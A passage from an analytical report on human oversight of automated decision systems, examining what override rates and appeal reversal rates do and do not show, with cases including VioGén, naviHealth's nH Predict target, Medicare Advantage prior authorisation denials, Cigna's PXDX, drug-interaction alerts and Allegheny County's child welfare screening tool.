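Less evidence is available from Spain, where police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

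A low override rate means more when the tool's ratings are spread across several levels than when nearly every case gets the same one. If a tool rates 95% of cases as low risk, an officer who wrote "low" on every form without reading it would agree with the tool 95% of the time.

The direction of the disagreements matters too. If officers agree with the tool in 95% of 10,000 assessments, they disagree in 500. The override rate is 5% whether they raised the rating in all 500 or lowered it in all 500. If they raised it because they believed the tool had underestimated the danger, they may have caught errors that could have led to someone's death. Lowering it may have withdrawn protection from people who needed it.

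An auditor would also need to know how long officers spent on each case, how well they understood the ratings and whether their superiors allowed overrides. The EDPS describes a different tool, EPV-R, which police and judges in the Basque Country use to predict severe violence by a partner. Its users reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results, and in some instances followed them uncritically. That is a reason to check the training of VioGén's users, but it doesn't show that they have the same problem.

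The tool's accuracy is also hard to establish, because its ratings influence what happens next. If police protect a woman rated as high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been a false alarm, or the protection may have worked. Low ratings that officers accepted are easier to check. An auditor could count how many preceded further violence and check whether those cases' files contained warning signs that a careful officer would have noticed.

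### How organisations produce agreement

Staff will usually agree with a system, without being ordered to, if disagreeing takes more work. Suppose a benefit officer has seven hours to review 40 files, or about ten minutes for each. He can accept an output with one click, but an override requires a written reason and a supervisor's signature, which take another 20 minutes. That is the time he would spend on two other files. If he is almost certain that one output is wrong and has serious doubts about four more, he will probably override only the first. The recorded override rate will then be 2.5%, although it would have been 12.5% if he had followed his own judgement.

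Written reasons are still useful because they help to separate informed overrides from hunches. But if reviewers must explain only their overrides, agreeing with the system is the quicker way to finish a file. An organisation could reduce this incentive by shortening the override form, or by also asking for reasons on a sample of acceptances.

The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from an override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. Suppose a loan officer thinks two applicants are equally good risks, but the model approves one and refuses the other. If he accepts the approval and the borrower defaults, he can say that the model got it wrong, but if he overrides the refusal and that borrower defaults, he is responsible. Even without pressure, staff may look less closely when they rarely find a mistake.

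Targets can have the same effect without mentioning overrides. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and many discrepancies led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, management rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. An employee who questioned a notice would have fallen behind on the target.

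Employees may also favour their employer's interests even when they have no target to meet. The EDPS cites field experiments on recruitment and lending that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran with 1,400 professionals. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when those interests were only implicit. If a system's errors save a company money, employees may be slow to correct them.

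### The naviHealth target

In the United States, naviHealth went further and reportedly made closeness to an algorithm's predictions a performance goal. The company, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages rehabilitation care for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient with others in a database of six million. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that described the goal.

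In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The case managers gathered the medical records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for more care or recommend ending payment, and a physician made the final decision. Former employees told Ross and Herman they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. Another had 27 patients to manage, and 40 in one recent week.

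UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to individual patients' care. The documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence of how managers enforced it is weaker because it comes mainly from three former employees, two of them anonymous.

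The target limited total days rather than the number of overrides. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101. A case manager could still give a stroke patient 12 extra days, but would then have to cut 11 days from the other nine patients' stays to meet the target.

The dispute over whether the target was company-wide matters because chance variation largely averages out over many patients but not over a few. Suppose the algorithm predicts 17 days per patient and is right on average, but actual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. For 100,000 patients, the total will typically be within about 0.15% of the prediction. For one case manager with 30 patients, it will typically be off by about 9%, and she would exceed the 1% limit almost half the time by chance. A company-wide miss could therefore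 be a useful sign that the predictions had drifted, but a case manager could reliably meet the target for her own patients only by adjusting their stays to fit the algorithm.

If managers enforced the target as the former employees described, the figure no longer measured the case managers' judgement. Two case managers might each have ten patients, with a predicted total of 100 days. The first thinks every prediction is right, and the second thinks three of her patients need another ten days each. If both fear for their jobs, both may finish at 101 days. An executive who saw a 1% difference for each could conclude that the algorithm was very accurate, even though the company had in effect required that result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

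UnitedHealth's point about the physicians is only a partial answer, because a physician who decides on extensions can correct the algorithm only if someone requests one. Lynch and the other former case managers said that reviewers rejected most such requests, "if case managers dared to ask," as Ross and Herman put it. If the disputed cases never reached the physicians, their records would show little disagreement.

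Like the ICO, the federal agency that runs Medicare responded with a rule about conduct. It told Ross and Herman that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict a length of stay, but cannot end care based on the prediction alone and must first have a qualified clinician reassess the patient. Medicare patients have since sued UnitedHealth over the algorithm.

### Whether requiring oversight makes matters worse

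Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that the problem lies partly in the rules themselves. He says oversight policies assume people can supervise algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. The policies also do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by saying a person will catch its mistakes, and when the person doesn't, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

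The EDPS shares much of this concern and warns against treating human oversight as a safety net that justifies a defective system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended some unsafe cancer treatments. The providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge the system.

A low override rate can worsen the problem Green describes. The agency first cites its reviewers as the reason the algorithm is safe to use, and later cites their agreement as proof that it is accurate, even though no one has tested whether the reviewers would notice an error.

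One reply is that Green's objection applies to bad oversight, and that organisations can do better. The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish clerks formally had the first but often lacked the second and third, and Robodebt's targets undermined the fourth. The conditions are sensible, but meeting them takes staff time, and an agency that automates to save staff time has little reason to give its reviewers more of it. Reviewers who meet all four conditions may still miss subtle errors, so the agency would also need to test them.

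A defender of oversight could also argue that a weak reviewer is better than none. Whether that is true depends largely on what the agency would have done without the oversight rule, which an override log doesn't show. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, review helps as long as staff don't spoil more decisions than they fix. But if the agency chose the algorithm only because a reviewer would be there, the reviewed algorithm should be compared with whatever the agency would have used instead, which might have been a better system or none.

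UK law offers another answer by treating a decision as solely automated if nobody is meaningfully involved, even when someone reviews it as a formality. The organisation must then provide further safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. This would remove much of the incentive for token review that worries Green if organisations classified their decisions correctly. Most of the employers in the ICO's findings had not, and the ICO discovered this only because it examined what their managers did.

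Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a say. The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from a more hopeful view but reaches a similar position, in a proposal that the EDPS summarises as "institutionalised distrust". He would design oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be mistaken or biased. Decisions would involve several people, supervisors would serve limited terms, and there would be a right to challenge the outcome in court. Organisations would also have to test how well their oversight works and publish the results.

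## Few appeals and many reversals: what each side infers

Appeals can catch mistakes that an organisation's own reviewers miss. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run insurance for which naviHealth manages rehabilitation care, few people appeal a denial, but most appeals succeed. An insurer can cite the small number of appeals as evidence that patients and doctors accept its denials as right, while critics cite the successful appeals as evidence that most denials are wrong.

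### Medicare Advantage in 2024

Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorisation for some services, which means the insurer must agree in advance to cover the treatment. If the insurer refuses, the patient or doctor can appeal. The figures for 2024 come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), in which KFF, a US health policy research non-profit, analyses data that insurers must send to the government. The counts of appeals below are calculated from KFF's rounded percentages.

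| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 52.8 million | |
| Denials, in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of decisions |
| Appealed denials | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Denials reversed on appeal, in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals, 9.3% of denials |
| Denials upheld on appeal | about 90,000 | 19.3% of appeals, 2.2% of denials |
| Denials nobody appealed | about 3.6 million | 88.5% of denials |

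These figures cover all prior authorisation decisions, whether or not software was involved, so they can't show how well automated systems perform. They also combine scans, chemotherapy and nursing-home stays, because the government doesn't collect the data by type of service. It is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

Insurers could reasonably argue from this table that most of their decisions are sound. They approved 92% of requests in full, and appeals changed only about 0.7% of all decisions. A patient's doctor, who knows the case, can appeal on the patient's behalf. A doctor who lets a denial stand may have decided that a cheaper scan would do, or that the request was marginal.

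Critics can reply that the insurer decides the first appeal itself and has to pay if the patient wins, so if it still reverses four out of five appealed denials, it is making a concession against its own interest. Data from earlier years also give the critics some support. The share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. If the people who appealed in 2019 had brought nearly all the strong cases, the additional appeals should have lowered the success rate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of services and insurers may also have changed.

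Neither side has direct evidence about the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. Patients let denials stand for many reasons other than agreement, such as being ill or not knowing they can appeal. And the critics have to assume that the appealed denials resemble the rest.

### Bounds on the error rate

If we assume for now that every reversal marks a wrong denial and that every upheld denial was right, then 9.3% of the denials in the table were wrong, 2.2% were right, and the remaining 88.5% are unknown. The total share of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the unknown denials were right, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

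In general, let *a* be the appeal rate and *v* the reversal rate. The lowest possible share of wrong denials is

*a* × *v*

and the highest is

1 − *a* × (1 − *v*).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher reversal rate raises both limits but doesn't bring them closer together. The range narrows only if more people appeal or someone examines the denials that nobody contested.

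The answer therefore depends almost entirely on those 3.6 million denials:

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | This share of all denials was wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% |
| 10% | 18.1% |
| 46% | 50% |
| 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 100% | 97.8% |

Critics' claim that most denials are wrong requires more than 46% of the unappealed denials to be wrong. That is well below the 80.7% among appealed denials, so the critics could be right even if people who appeal have much stronger cases than people who don't. An insurer's claim that nine in ten of its denials are right is harder to support, because it requires fewer than 1% of the unappealed denials to be wrong. Patients and doctors would have to be remarkably good at spotting the denials worth contesting. The weaker claim that most denials are right could still be true.

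Comparing insurers is no easier. Among the large insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate in 2024, at 1.6%, and the lowest reversal rate, at 51%. Its denials could have been wrong anywhere from 0.8% to 99.2% of the time, even though either figure alone makes its record look good. Because so few people appealed, less is known about Kaiser's denials than about those of insurers with more appeals. Kaiser is also unusual in generally running its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone files an appeal.

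The government-run version of Medicare requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of its denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. The same calculation gives a range of 1.8% to 95.4%, which overlaps almost completely with the range for Medicare Advantage, so these figures don't show that the government's denials were more accurate than the private insurers'.

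### What a reversal shows

The calculation so far treats every successful appeal as proof of a mistake. KFF notes that a high reversal rate could instead mean that the original requests lacked the documents needed to justify the service. An insurer may refuse a nursing-home stay because the hospital left out the physiotherapist's notes, then agree to pay once it sees them. As with the benefit office that first saw a claimant's payslip on appeal, the insurer's refusal was correct given the documents it had, even though the patient needed the stay.

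If half of the 2024 reversals happened this way, and a denial counts as wrong only if it was wrong given the documents available, the minimum share of denials that were wrong falls from 9.3% to about 4.6%, and the maximum from 97.8% to about 93.1%. If the standard is whether the patient qualified for the treatment, these denials still count as errors. Defenders of the software will prefer the first standard and patients the second, and both standards can be reasonable. KFF notes that the patient may have waited longer for treatment either way.

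Missing documents do not entirely excuse the insurer. If its system refuses incomplete requests at once, when a phone call would have produced the missing page, the insurer has chosen a process that turns missing paperwork into denials. To distinguish missing paperwork from mistaken decisions, the insurer could record, for each reversal, whether the appeal included anything new. A reversal based on the same file is much better evidence of a mistake than one based on new documents.

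The count also includes partial reversals. KFF gives the example of an insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions, which counts as a denial. If the insurer allows an eleventh session on appeal, the appeal counts as a reversal, even though the insurer has refused the other three sessions twice.

The other assumption, that every upheld denial was right, is no safer, because the insurer is reviewing its own decision and may repeat its mistake. If we drop both assumptions, the reported rates no longer limit what the share of wrong denials could be.

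### The 90% error rate claimed for nH Predict

The same arithmetic applies to the claim that UnitedHealth denied care using an algorithm with a 90% error rate. The claim comes from *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the lawsuit over naviHealth's length-of-stay algorithm, nH Predict. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for less than three weeks, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

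In their original *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth knew the model had a 90% error rate. They based this figure on their claim, in a later paragraph, that over 90% of denials are reversed, either through internal appeals or by a federal administrative law judge. They cite no source for this claim and make it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but doesn't claim to know first-hand. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the claim and adds that over 80% of prior authorisation denials are reversed on appeal, citing a 2023 statement by Senator Richard Blumenthal.

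The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed and two fail. Nobody has contested the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The plaintiffs' 90% is within that range, but these figures don't establish it.

Even this range combines two different groups of people. For the 0.2%, the plaintiffs cite a KFF study of plans sold in 2021 on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mainly serve people too young for Medicare. The study didn't cover Medicare Advantage or nH Predict. The denominator may also have shifted from denials to policyholders. PBS, reporting what appears to be the same federal data, describes the 0.2% as a share of more than 49 million denials. The two rates can differ because a patient who appeals one of her ten denials has appealed only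 10% of them but still counts as a policyholder who appealed.

In 2026, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published better figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth processed half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth's reversal rate was 99.7%, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in the trade outlet Becker's.

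The plaintiffs' claim about reversals is therefore plausible, at least for nursing-home admissions, but the reversal rate still isn't an error rate. HHS OIG gives no separate appeal rate for naviHealth, but if it was also 18%, between 17.5% and 99.5% of naviHealth's denials were wrong. That minimum is nearly a hundred times the minimum from the complaint, and critics would do better to cite it. HHS OIG concluded only that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and that the unappealed denials were a cause for concern.

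These figures do not cover Lokken's situation, in which the insurer ended a stay it had already been paying for. Reversal rates also differ by type of care. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, shows that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rate was 43%, ranging from 14% to 86% across insurers, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). naviHealth denied about 70% of the requests it handled for these two types of care, compared with 14% for nursing facilities. A single reversal rate for all of naviHealth's decisions would hide these differences.

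Even if most denials are wrong, the algorithm may not be. Suppose naviHealth denies 140 of 1,000 nursing home requests, 90% of those denials are wrong, and every approval is right. Then 126 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, an error rate of 12.6%. Those are also the company's decisions, whereas nH Predict predicts length of stay. The company could refuse care it had promised to cover even if the prediction was accurate. UnitedHealthcare told The Minnesota Star Tribune, in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), that the naviHealth tool helps staff and families plan care.

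Another of the plaintiffs' allegations weakens the 90% figure as a measure of error. They say that when a patient reaches an administrative law judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay, so that nobody completes the appeals process and gains the right to sue. If so, some reversals happened without anyone ruling on whether the denial was right. UnitedHealth may have given in because it couldn't defend the denial, or because a hearing would have cost more than the claim.

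The patients' stories cast doubt on the assumption that upheld denials are right. Four of the first five patients in the amended complaint lost at least one appeal. One of them, Carol Clemens, appealed in December 2023, when she couldn't walk unaided or eat solid food, and an outside review organisation upheld the denial. According to the complaint, she went home on 3 January, fell three days later, and was in hospital with a brain bleed by 9 January. If her account is accurate, the denial was probably wrong even though an independent reviewer upheld it. These patients aren't typical of everyone who appeals, since people who lose have more reason to sue.

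No court has yet decided whether the 90% reversal figure is true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to proceed, both about whether UnitedHealth had honoured its insurance contracts. A judge doesn't test the plaintiffs' facts at that stage, and the ruling attributed the reversal figures to the plaintiffs, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). The plaintiffs might also win without proving the 90% figure. If the contract promised that clinicians would decide on coverage and an algorithm decided instead, UnitedHealth broke its promise however accurate the algorithm was.

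In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They include information on how the company built nH Predict and whether it intended the tool to replace doctors, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The documents could reveal far more about the algorithm than the appeal figures do. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Both dates may change. In September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs another month to disclose their experts,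 and asked both sides to propose other extensions.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Some accounts mix the nH Predict figures with a separate case about Cigna, another large insurer. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which let the company's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they used it to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

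The 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors didn't review the claims individually, but it doesn't show how many of the claims Cigna should have paid. A rule that rejects a test for patients who lack a listed diagnosis could be right nearly every time even if nobody reads the file, or it could be badly wrong.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then a member of Congress, tried to fill this gap with appeal figures from elsewhere. As ProPublica reported, she wrote to Cigna about prior authorisation denials, of which about 80% are overturned on appeal. "If these figures are at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, she argued, its customers were paying for care that their insurance should have covered. She was right to make this conditional, and the condition is hard to meet, because PXDX refused payment for tests and procedures, while the 80% comes from a process that approves or refuses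 treatment in advance.

PBS opened its report on Cigna with the 0.2% appeal rate, which covers many insurers and isn't a figure for PXDX. None of the evidence shows a single algorithm that denies claims in 1.2 seconds, is wrong 90% of the time and faces appeals from 0.2% of patients, but a reader who combines the stories could easily believe that one exists. In the separate Cigna lawsuit, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of three million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

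### The figures for 2025

In 2026 a new federal rule required insurers to publish prior authorisation figures on their websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the figures from the largest insurers. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance.

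KFF calculated the Medicare Advantage reversal rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) differently, so the two figures don't establish that the rate fell. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and both ordinary and urgent requests. The 2025 figure covers only six insurers, with 69% of all members, and excludes urgent requests because insurers didn't have to publish the results of appeals against denials of those requests.

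KFF also weighted the 2025 results by each insurer's membership rather than by its number of appeals, and this alone could account for the difference. For example, two insurers might have equal membership, but one decides 90,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, while the other decides 10,000 and reverses 40%. Their combined reversal rate is 85% if every appeal counts equally, but 65% if the insurers are weighted by membership. Real insurers' reversal rates differ by about this much. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser reversed 40%.

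The gap in reversal rates between the three programmes is also ambiguous. Critics could take the higher rate in Medicare Advantage (67%, against 43% for marketplace plans) as a sign that its insurers make worse initial decisions. However, when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which does not happen in the other two programmes. HHS OIG has suggested that this could encourage insurers to look more carefully at appeals, in which case the higher rate would come partly from a better appeals process. An insurer in another programme could report a lower reversal rate simply by rejecting appeals that deserved to succeed.

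Insurers have to publish the percentage of appeals that succeeded, but not how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. Without the appeal rate, nobody can calculate bounds on the share of denials that were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, 67% of appeals succeeded. If patients appealed half of all denials, between 33.5% and 83.5% of the denials were wrong. If they appealed one in 500, the range is 0.1% to 99.9%. Medicare Advantage insurers report their appeal counts to the government separately, so researchers may be able to fill in the missing counts later. The missing counts matter more for Medicaid and the marketplace, where uniform federal reporting of this kind is new.

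### Platforms and account bans

Online platforms and AI companies face the same problem when they remove posts or close accounts, but their reversal rates can be low. An AI company might ban a million accounts in six months, mostly through automated checks for spam and fraud. If the owners of 40,000 accounts appeal and the company restores 1,200 of those accounts, the appeal rate is 4% and the reversal rate is 3%.

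The company can now cite both figures in its defence, since few people appealed and it judged almost all of their appeals to be unfounded. Critics can no longer point to a high reversal rate. But the share of wrong bans could be anywhere from 0.12% to 96.1%, because 960,000 owners never appealed. Some of them were spammers who expected to lose. Others may have opened a new account, which takes less effort than an appeal.

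Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users of online platforms can complain to the platform and can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. The reversal rate for each route is calculated from a different set of cases. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, receives 30,000 complaints and restores 9,000 posts. Of the 21,000 users whose complaints failed, 200 go to an outside body, which sides with 100 of them. The platform can report that it reversed 30% of contested removals, and a critic can report that independent reviewers found it wrong half the time. The critic's figure is based on only 200 of the million removals, and those 200 were selected by the users who chose to pursue them.

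## Whether people override the decisions that are wrong

An appeal gives a decision a second look, whereas an override records only that one person disagreed with the software, and the log rarely shows which of them was right. Some people blame the model for a high override rate, and others blame the staff. Researchers can test these explanations by checking whether reviewers override wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

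The test requires a way to identify wrong outputs without relying on the reviewer's opinion. In hospitals, experts can reread the patient's file. Identifying wrong outputs is harder in courts and hiring offices, because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, or a rejected applicant if hired.

### Drug warnings

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn that the drug interacts badly with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning, and usually overrides it. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision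 Support Systems* reports a rate of 92% for one hospital's interaction alerts and lists other studies from the past 20 years with rates between 58% and 96%.

High override rates for drug warnings could mean that the software warns about almost everything or that doctors have stopped reading the warnings. To tell which, researchers use an appropriateness review, in which clinicians read the record afterwards and judge whether the prescriber had a good reason to override the warning. Even if two drugs interact, an override can be appropriate if the prescriber knew that the patient had taken both for years without trouble, or ordered blood tests to watch for the danger. The rating is an expert opinion of the decision and does not show whether the override harmed the patient.

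*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a review of overridden drug interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, the practices' software issued 24,849 interaction alerts, and prescribers accepted 40%. The researchers took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage.

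If those overrides were typical, prescribers would have overridden 600 of every 1,000 alerts, about 409 of them rightly and 191 wrongly. Even if all 400 accepted alerts mattered, prescribers would have dismissed 191 of 591 important warnings, or nearly a third. The true share for these practices is probably lower, because the sample came from the heaviest overriders. The review also left out accepted alerts, so it could not include cases in which a doctor gave up a useful drug because of a needless warning.

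At another large teaching hospital, doctors overrode far more warnings but seem to have had better reasons. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers there overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, or about 25 for every 1,000 reviewed overrides.

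The software caused much of the problem. Almost half of the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners. The software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period, so a patient who stopped one drug on Monday and started the other on Tuesday could trigger a warning about two drugs she never took together. It also did not use heart rhythm measurements that would have ruled out some of the dangers.

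The two reviews used different standards, and a busy pharmacist may accept an override that a researcher would mark as inappropriate. The contrast still makes sense, because the Harvard-affiliated practices had screened their alerts to minimize unimportant warnings, so a larger share of the remaining alerts probably deserved attention. Better alerts should lower the override rate, but a doctor who still overrides out of habit is more likely to dismiss a real danger.

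A single override rate can also combine warnings of very different value. Prescribers at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For inpatients, the software issued 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Among the 307 alerts that researchers assessed, drug-allergy warnings were the ones prescribers most often overrode wrongly, and the possible consequences ranged from hives to anaphylactic shock. Doctors who see about three warnings for every drug may well override an important one, a problem known as alert fatigue. Removing useless warnings would probably do more good than asking doctors to be more careful.

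### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Models usually make mistakes on cases that people also find difficult. If a reviewer misses such a mistake, it is hard to tell whether she trusted the model too much or whether nobody could have caught it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, wrong outputs came from a software fault rather than from the difficulty of the cases.

Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20. A high score means the children are more likely to be placed outside their home or reported again. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, but a worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

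The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for events that were in a family's record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

This comes close to a natural experiment on detection. The workers did not choose which cases the fault affected, and the researchers could calculate the score that the tool should have shown. It would have been unethical to run the same test deliberately by giving workers false scores about children who might be in danger.

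The workers declined to send 34% of the cases labelled mandatory for investigation, and 43% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the investigated families opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher and for 15% of the others.

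Workers paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that should have carried the mandatory label, up from 58% of comparable cases before, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Workers declined 43% of the wrong mandatory labels, but they also declined about 33% of the correct ones. If one label in ten were wrong, then out of 1,000 labels, workers would decline 43 of the 100 wrong ones and about 297 of the 900 correct ones. Only 13% of the declined labels would be wrong, compared with 10% of all labels, so an override would be weak evidence that the software had made a mistake. Many of the 297 may still have been sensible decisions, because the score measures only some of the risks, and the county also expects workers to consider what the caller said and whether anyone has investigated the family recently.

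This was only close to a natural experiment. A query that wrongly returned zero changed nothing for a family with no record, so the affected families differed from the others. In some cases the recalculated score reflected facts that had changed after the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. A score also counts as wrong here only in the sense that it differed from the recalculated one, which may itself have been a poor forecast for the child.

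The workers also may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. They could still listen to the call and look up the family's history, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they may have just judged the family on that information. This was enough to correct many individual decisions, but it doesn't mean they would have reported a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether workers trained after the launch would do as well.

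How well reviewers detect errors can depend on the direction of the error. The Allegheny workers corrected scores that were too low much more consistently than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite pattern in Maryland, where human mistakes had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges there tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

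### Algorithm aversion

Reviewers can also override outputs that are better than their own judgement. One cause is algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In experiments summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people relied on an algorithm less when they saw it repeat the same mistake, and some still preferred a human forecast despite clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. People also knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the result, and having that control made them more willing to use the algorithm.

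Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect to automation bias, and the two tend to appear in different kinds of work. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control, where a careful person could in principle discover the correct answer. Algorithm aversion appears mainly in forecasts of human behaviour, such as which students will do well or which defendants will miss their court date. Like credit scores, these forecasts can be accurate overall and still often look wrong in individual cases, so a judge has many chances to see the algorithm appear to fail.

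Overriding a good forecast is not in itself evidence of aversion, because the reviewer may have other goals or may have information that the model lacks. To find out whether that information improves decisions, researchers have to compare the outcomes of overrides with what would have happened without them.

### Hiring against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they chose.

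When a manager hired a yellow applicant, the researchers counted one exception for each green applicant who went without a job. When a manager hired a red applicant, they counted one for each yellow or green applicant who did. They divided the total by the most exceptions the manager could have made with those applicants, and the average was 22%. This differs from an ordinary override rate because one decision can count as many exceptions. A manager who hires one yellow applicant and turns away 100 green ones has made 100 exceptions.

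The firms cared most about how long people stayed, because they paid for weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above the average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made the most exceptions should have had the best hires.

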